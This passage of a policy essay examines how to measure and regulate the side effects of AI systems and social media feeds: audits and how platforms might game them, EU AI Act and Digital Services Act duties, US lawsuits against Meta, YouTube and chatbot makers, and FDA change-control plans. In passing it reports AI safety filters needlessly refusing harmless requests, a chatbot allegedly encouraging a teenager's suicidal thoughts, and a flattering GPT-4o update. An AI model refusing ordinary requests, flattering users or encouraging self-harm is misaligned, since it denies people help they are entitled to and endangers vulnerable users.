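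With AI assistants, a false alarm is often a needless refusal. A safety filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests refuses 10,000 of every million. Such a refusal could harm someone asking about a safe dose of a medicine. A company can reduce needless refusals by sending doubtful requests to a slower, more accurate check, or by answering the safe part of the question.

Slow checks delay what users see. Piccardi and colleagues' extension added about three seconds the first time someone opened the feed, which users would notice on a commercial app. A company could avoid most of this delay by scoring each post once, when its author publishes it, and reusing the score for every reader. Some checks also need more computing than others. Anthropic's Clio needs little because it analyses conversations afterwards and can work on a sample, whereas a filter has to check every answer before the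 user sees it.

Delaying a whole system can do far more harm if the system works. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a regulator held back such a system for a year in a region that screens 100,000 women, doctors would miss about 140 cancers or find them later. The delay might still be worthwhile if the system had a fair chance of failing in that region, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan. Releasing the system in a few hospitals first would let doctors find out whether it works there, and would give up less of the benefit than a full delay.

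Privacy limits how much auditors can learn. Cen and Shah's audit can run on invented users, so it needs almost no personal data, although the feeds still contain posts by real people. But like any test with artificial accounts, it can't measure effects on people's lives. Studying those effects requires real users' data.

### The burden on small firms

Many compliance costs are fixed. A $200,000 audit would take 10% of revenue at a company with $2 million in sales, but only 0.0002% at one with $100 billion. The same rule could therefore force small firms out of the market while barely affecting a large one.

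The best evidence comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. It estimates that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps arriving fell by half.

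*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, shortly after the GDPR took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. The shares of suppliers owned by Google and Facebook grew. Overall, these changes had faded by the end of 2018, although an effect persisted in advertising.

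The GDPR reduced consumers' choice, but the figures don't show that it did more harm than good, because neither study put a value on the privacy people gained. Some of the apps that disappeared may also have been profitable only because they misused data. The results apply only partly to AI, since a rule about testing outcomes would require different work from a rule about personal data. Still, they are a good reason to make the heaviest duties depend on how many people a system reaches. A feed with 100 million users can spread the cost of a yearly audit over all of them, and its side effects also reach more people than a small feed's.

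### Gaming the measure

Goodhart's law also applies to the measures auditors use, but here the company's staff do the optimising. The platform that passed the audit by adding variety is one example, and there are simpler ways to cheat.

Huleihel and Refael note that a platform could comply while the auditor is testing it and return to its old behaviour afterwards. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. A feed algorithm would detect an audit more easily if auditors always used invented users with unusually tidy histories. Huleihel and Refael's own audit follows feeds over time, which makes temporary compliance harder.

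The audit compares numerical descriptions of posts. Cen and Shah warn that a platform that controls these descriptions could also cheat by leaving out whatever distinguishes the feeds. If the descriptions record a post's topic and length but not its slant, a left-leaning feed and a right-leaning one will look the same.

The choice of test users also matters. Suppose an auditor changes a user's stated sexual orientation and nothing else. An algorithm that ignores the stated orientation but infers it from the pages the user likes would treat both versions of the user alike and pass the audit. To catch this, the auditor would also have to change the related clues, and deciding which ones takes judgement.

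Auditors can make an audit harder to game by keeping their test cases secret, testing at random times and writing their own descriptions of the posts. They can also compare the audit's results with outcomes among real users. If a platform's score improves every year while independent surveys find no change, the score has probably stopped measuring what it was meant to. Each of these precautions makes an audit more expensive, so a very cheap audit is probably easy to game.

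### When a trade-off is unavoidable

By Cen and Shah's definition, a rule makes a system less effective whenever every best-scoring option breaks it. This always happens when the harm helps produce the score. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others found in a field experiment, cited by Stray and colleagues, that toxic posts increase engagement. If a platform already uses such posts to maximize engagement, removing them must lower engagement, and no redesign will fully recover the loss.

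A shared resource has the same effect once there is no waste left to cut. In the call centre, for example, taking more care over each call would then mean handling fewer calls.

The loss that Cen and Shah define can never be negative, because it compares the best option under the rule with the best option overall. But real companies seldom use their best option, and one that doesn't can gain from a rule that makes it look for alternatives, just as the side-effect penalty raised some agents' scores in SafeLife. This possibility has to be tested in each case, and a regulator would be unwise to count on it.

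When monitoring or regulation still makes a system less effective, somebody has to decide how much loss is acceptable, as a designer does when setting the slack for a self-driving car. It helps to describe the loss in terms of the people it affects. If people spend two minutes less on an app each day, the company loses advertising, but a user who wanted to stop scrolling may benefit. A patient whose scan goes unread because of a false alarm loses something much more important.

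The cost also depends on how many companies have to comply. If only one platform removes posts that people find hard to resist, some of its users may move to a rival that still shows those posts. Users have fewer places to go when every platform has to remove them, so each company loses less than it would by acting alone. A company may therefore be able to afford a safeguard that the law imposes on everyone, even if it couldn't afford to adopt the same safeguard voluntarily.

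## What does the law require, and how is it enforced?

Suppose a video app keeps teenagers awake at night. A law could make the company monitor and report the problem, make it reduce the problem, or let the teenagers sue. It could also require approval before the company changes the app, or tax whatever causes the harm. The European Union mostly requires companies to monitor and reduce harm. The United States has relied on lawsuits for social media and on advance approval for medical software. These approaches differ in how much they control what happens to people, and in how much work they create for companies whose products do no harm.

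### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 72 requires the developer of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system too, and to tell the developer about serious incidents.

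Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to a national authority. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

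The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due within 15 days of the developer learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if infrastructure was disrupted. The developer must then investigate and correct the fault.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) still gives the original date of August 2026. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

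The AI Act will probably catch sudden harms better than gradual ones. If a hiring tool began to reject women because of their sex, that would breach discrimination law and count as a serious incident. If recruiters slowly lost the ability to judge applications themselves, that would not be a reportable incident, and the developer's monitoring plan would not have to measure it. Social media feeds and ordinary chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list.

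Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the broader criticism that rules about process show what steps a company took but not what happened to people as a result. They also point out that a company that records a weakness and doesn't fix it creates evidence for anyone who later sues, so a company that never looks has a legal advantage. Compulsory monitoring reduces this advantage, but companies still have a reason to describe their problems vaguely.

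They propose independent certification based on outcomes, so that buyers could recognise and pay for safer systems. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with better responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Certification might help investors like these, but it would do less for people who never chose the product, because it works by influencing buyers.

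### Duties to reduce harm under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to regulating side effects directly. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have to do four things:

1. Every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, assess the risks that their design creates. These include risks to children and to people's physical and mental well-being.
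2. Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.
3. Pay for a yearly independent audit.
4. Give approved researchers access to data for studying the risks.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It doesn't have to prove that an app made any particular teenager ill, only that the company failed to assess a risk or do enough about it. This avoids much of the difficulty of establishing causes, but the Commission could also order an expensive redesign to prevent a harm nobody has measured. Researchers' access to data is therefore important, because they could use it to find out whether the harm is real and whether the redesign reduced it.

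In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about the design of feeds:

| Month | Service | Main criticism | Changes sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Endless scrolling puts users into "autopilot mode", and screen-time tools are easy to dismiss | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommendations |
| July | Facebook and Instagram | Autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use | Disable autoplay and infinite scroll, make recommendations less dependent on engagement |
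| November | TikTok | The "For You" feed repeats videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

According to *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), the February action was the first to concern a platform's harmful design rather than illegal content, data protection or competition. There was a partial precedent in 2024, when TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme in the EU that gave TikTok Lite users points for watching videos, after the Commission raised concerns about addiction.

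TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker (2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

In *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, Duffy reports Meta's reply that its Teen Accounts let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. The Commission responds that parents need time and some technical skill to use such controls. An outside test by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University supports the Commission's doubts. They found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either did not work or were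 too hard to find. They also criticised the time reminders as easy to dismiss. Meta said the reminders were working as intended, because they were meant to leave the decision to the teenager.

### Would the changes to TikTok work?

The November proposals seem the most promising because they would change what TikTok's algorithm optimises. The Commission says the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something (Society for Computers and Law, *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*). If that is right, it would explain users' complaints that the "Not Interested" button doesn't work.

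Removing viewing time as a signal might not be enough, because a person with an eating disorder may also "like" dieting videos, search for them or follow their creators, and an algorithm could infer the same interest from that. The demand for regular testing is therefore as important as the ban on a single signal. A randomised holdout could show whether turning off viewing time reduces how much of this material users see and improves how they feel.

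All three sets of findings are preliminary. A company can respond to them, and the Commission then consults a board of national regulators before it decides. The February findings on TikTok were still preliminary in November, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. Cecilia Isola, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, expected the case to take a long time because earlier ones had lasted a year or more.

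The Commission has finished some cases about what companies disclose, which is easier to check than whether a feed harms anyone. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue ticks, a poor public archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The same month, TikTok avoided a decision on its adverts by making binding commitments (Society for Computers and Law, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*).

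### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, the main pressure on social media feeds has come from courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had led to anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

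The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30% (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). It then recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In total, Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

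Meta argued that Kaley's difficult childhood caused her problems, and YouTube argued that its records showed she used the site only briefly each day. Her lawyer replied that a hard childhood made protection more important, and that she had often watched YouTube without logging in. The jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, so it could accept that other causes contributed. Its verdict rests on the evidence in one person's case and doesn't settle the scientific dispute over whether these platforms harm teenagers in general.

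Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to order a new trial. Both companies appealed in July, Huamani (2026) reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*. An appeal court will probably have to consider Section 230, a US law from 1996 that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over features such as autoplay rather than particular posts.

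Critics think this distinction is false. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that kept its infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations but showed only videos of paint drying, so the harm must come from the content. It also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that arranging other people's posts is an editorial decision of the kind publishers make. On this view, if courts can penalise that decision as a "design choice", Section 230 protects almost nothing, and even a small forum that sorts posts by date could be sued.

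The paint example shows that a harmful design needs interesting content to do harm, but the design can still be to blame. Measuring the design's effect requires changing it while keeping the content the same. Milli and colleagues came close to this when they compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed and found that the engagement ranking made readers angrier.

Goldman's point is much stronger for ranking than for other features. A court that penalises a ranking formula penalises a choice about which posts people see first. A limit on overnight notifications applies whatever the posts say, so it interferes far less with editorial judgement. Courts could reduce the risk to free speech by concentrating on such features, but they would then leave ranking alone.

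### Treating harm as pollution

In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had misled the public about the safety of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations, which led to a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation.

In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled separately that Meta's platforms were a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. States have used public nuisance claims against polluting factories and makers of lead paint. Such claims suit harms with many causes, because a factory owner can be liable for part of the smoke in a valley even if other factories add to it. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund for screening, treatment and education. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compares the fund to the cost of an environmental clean-up.

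The judge also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico, including a limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram (about three hours a day), no notifications overnight or during school hours, and hidden "like" counts unless a parent agrees otherwise. Meta must keep giving researchers access to its content library, and university ethics boards, rather than the company, must decide who may use it.

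But Biedscheid declined to restrict infinite scroll or autoplay. He reasoned that an order against Meta alone would damage it unreasonably, because rivals use the same features, and that it might also conflict with Section 230 and the right to free speech. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his conclusion that such rules require "legislative or executive branch action". A court can bind only the parties before it, which is a serious weakness when competition helps to cause the harm.

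The order's effect on teenagers is unknown. Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for the changes (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, warns in the same article that evidence against any single feature will be weaker than evidence against the features combined. If she is right, a court that removes a few features may achieve less than it expects, and tests of one feature at a time will understate the harm.

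### Meta's agreement with the states

On 26 August 2026, several days into a trial in California, Meta settled a larger case brought by most US states. Reported totals range from about $17 billion to $18 billion, and roughly 30% depends on what Meta's rivals do. The lowest reported guaranteed sum is $12.1 billion, which PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* attributes to New Jersey's attorney general.

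The agreement requires Meta to change its apps for teenagers:

- Facebook and Instagram share a two-hour daily limit, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. This limit lasts five years (Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*).
- Both apps are blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. by default.
- Teenagers can choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, and parents can make either setting the default (EPIC, an American privacy group, lists these terms).
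- An independent auditor will judge whether the features are in place and whether they work, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

The conditional payment is an unusual attempt to solve the problem that Biedscheid described. News From The States puts it at $5.3 billion, which Meta will owe only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions. Meta's own limit would then also fall to one hour a day on each app. Meta (2026) says the protections will be "truly effective" only if its rivals adopt them. That claim serves Meta's commercial interest, since it would otherwise lose teenagers' time to other apps, but it is probably also true. A teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok, and the students who would have paid to get everyone off Instagram did not want to leave alone. The arrangement is weak because neither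 rival had signed.

The full $18 billion is only 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta will pay it over ten years. Florida rejected the deal as too small. The time limits may cost the company more than the fine, because they reduce the viewing it sells to advertisers.

Individual claims continue. *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* (Morris) cites a count of about 9,800 pending cases against the four largest companies, some 2,000 of them from school districts. If each of the other 7,800 ended like Kaley's, the companies would owe about $47 billion, but many would fail or settle for less. A second Los Angeles trial was due in November 2026, but Meta and then Snap settled before it began.

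Confidential settlements compensate people sooner than trials do, but they also keep evidence from the public, including researchers and regulators. Documents at Kaley's trial, for example, showed that Meta allowed face-altering filters after employees and 18 experts had warned that the filters could be harmful.

### Chatbots in court

Section 230 is harder to apply in lawsuits over chatbots, because it covers material that somebody else provides, and the company's own model writes a chatbot's answers. Courts have not yet decided whether it applies.

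In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to proceed in May 2025, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s that November. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

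Causation is as hard to prove in such cases as it was in Kaley's, but the evidence can be much better. A chatbot transcript records the model's replies and may include the user's own account of how they feel, while the record from a feed is a list of videos. A transcript still can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Some states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. California also requires companies to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

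The crisis procedures are sensible and cheap, since a company can check its model's replies before release. The reminders seem less promising. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a flattering reply as AI-generated did not significantly change its effect, and the Commission found that TikTok's and Meta's time reminders were easy to dismiss. From July 2027, companies must also tell California how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in distress or because the software became better at detecting distress, so it won't show on its own whether the law saved lives.

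New Mexico's order against Meta is stricter on one point. It requires the company to stop users under 18 from having romantic or sexual conversations with its chatbots, a result that an inspector could test directly.

### Approving changes in advance

Rules for medical products are traditionally designed for products that stay the same after approval, but developers may want to retrain AI software every few months. Requiring a new application each time would delay improvements, while allowing any change could mean that the product in use is no longer the one the regulator approved.

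The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through *predetermined change control plans*, which Congress authorised in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve.
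3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

After approval, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again if it follows the protocol. Suppose a company sells software that finds growths during a colonoscopy. Its plan lets it retrain the software on images from new cameras and release the new version to hospitals if that version finds at least 95% of the growths in a fixed set of test videos and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wants the software to judge whether a growth is cancerous, it has to apply again, because that is a different use.

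Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning after its release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one.

This approach controls outcomes well only if the plan names them. The test in the example would miss a decline in doctors' unaided skill. A regulator could also require measuring how many growths doctors find in a sample of examinations done without the software, and acting if the number falls.

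A similar plan could cover some risks of chatbots. If OpenAI had committed in advance to a limit on flattery and a test for it, the GPT-4o update would probably have failed before release. But OpenAI had no such release test, and a regulator might not have asked for one. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single intended use to test against. Change plans therefore work better for narrow tools, or for a short list of known dangers in broad ones.

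### When to use lawsuits and when to use rules

The economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when it is better to set safety rules in advance and when to make people pay for the harm they cause. He compared the two on four points:

- *Knowledge.* If companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of precautions, liability is better, because it lets each company choose its own precautions.
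- *Ability to pay.* If the harm could exceed everything a company owns, the threat of damages is too weak, and rules are better.
- *Chance of escaping a lawsuit.* If victims are scattered, can't identify the cause or notice the harm only years later, rules are again better.
- *Administrative cost.* Courts spend money only when harm leads to a claim, whereas regulators have to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones. This favours liability.

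For the side effects of AI, the chance of escaping a lawsuit often matters most. Suppose a feed does $100 of harm to each of a million people, $100 million in total, and a $30 million redesign would prevent it. Hardly anyone will sue over $100. If the company expects to pay for only 10% of the harm, it saves $20 million by skipping the redesign, even though the redesign would leave society $70 million better off. The slight loss of satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured would never justify a trial, as Kaley's severe harm did.

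Liability has an advantage over regulation, however, because platforms have far better data on their users than any regulator does and know which redesigns are cheap. Shavell concluded that a combination of the two often works best, and that seems right here. Rules can make companies measure and disclose the common, minor effects, and liability can give them a reason to prevent severe ones that no regulator has thought of. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, also gives the public some of what companies know.

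A tax avoids the need to identify victims, but it requires a quantity that tracks the harm, such as carbon emissions. If a data centre emits 100,000 tonnes a year and its operator can prevent 40,000 of them at $30 a tonne, a tax of $50 a tonne will lead the operator to do so without any official having to know how. The operator will then pay $3 million a year on the remaining 60,000 tonnes, which gives it a reason to look for further cuts in emissions.

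A feed has no equally convenient measure of harm to tax. A tax on viewing time would charge the same for an hour that someone enjoyed as for one they regretted. Taxes therefore suit AI's electricity use, water use and carbon emissions much better than its effects on people.

Compulsory insurance would help with companies too small to pay for the harm they do. An insurer that expects large claims can charge more or insist on an audit, which gives companies a financial reason to improve safety before anyone is hurt. But insurers need records of past losses to set a fair price, and these barely exist for most AI harms. One faulty model could also harm the customers of thousands of deployers, leaving insurers with many claims at once. And if an insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful.

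| Form of law | Control over outcomes | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and reporting duties | Weak for gradual harms, better for sudden ones | Paperwork for every company covered |
| Duties to assess and reduce effects | Potentially strong, but slow to enforce | Assessments, audits and redesigns, mostly for large platforms |
| Liability | Strong for severe harm to identifiable people, weak for small or scattered harm | Legal costs and years of uncertainty |
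| Advance approval of changes | Strong for effects named in the plan | Testing, and expert staff at the regulator |
| Taxes | Strong if a meter can record the harm | Low once the meter exists |

### What the rules have changed so far

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so they have not changed any outcomes. The EU's reporting rules for data centres have produced data on energy use, but reporting doesn't itself cut consumption. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms have produced yearly risk assessments and audits, but the Commission's findings suggest that some of these were inadequate.

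The DSA ended TikTok Lite's reward scheme in the EU and requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. Lawsuits led Meta to promise limits for teenagers, and probably contributed to Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for children. In these cases, lawsuits have changed product design more than the DSA has so far, although the European Commission's proposals for TikTok and Meta would go further if they became final.

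None of these measures has yet been shown to make users healthier or happier. The agreement between Meta and the states offers a good chance to find out, because it includes an auditor who must consider effectiveness and because not every state joined. If Meta leaves its settings unchanged in Florida, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep and mood there with changes in neighbouring states. They could also make a comparison if Meta introduced the limits in stages rather than everywhere at once.
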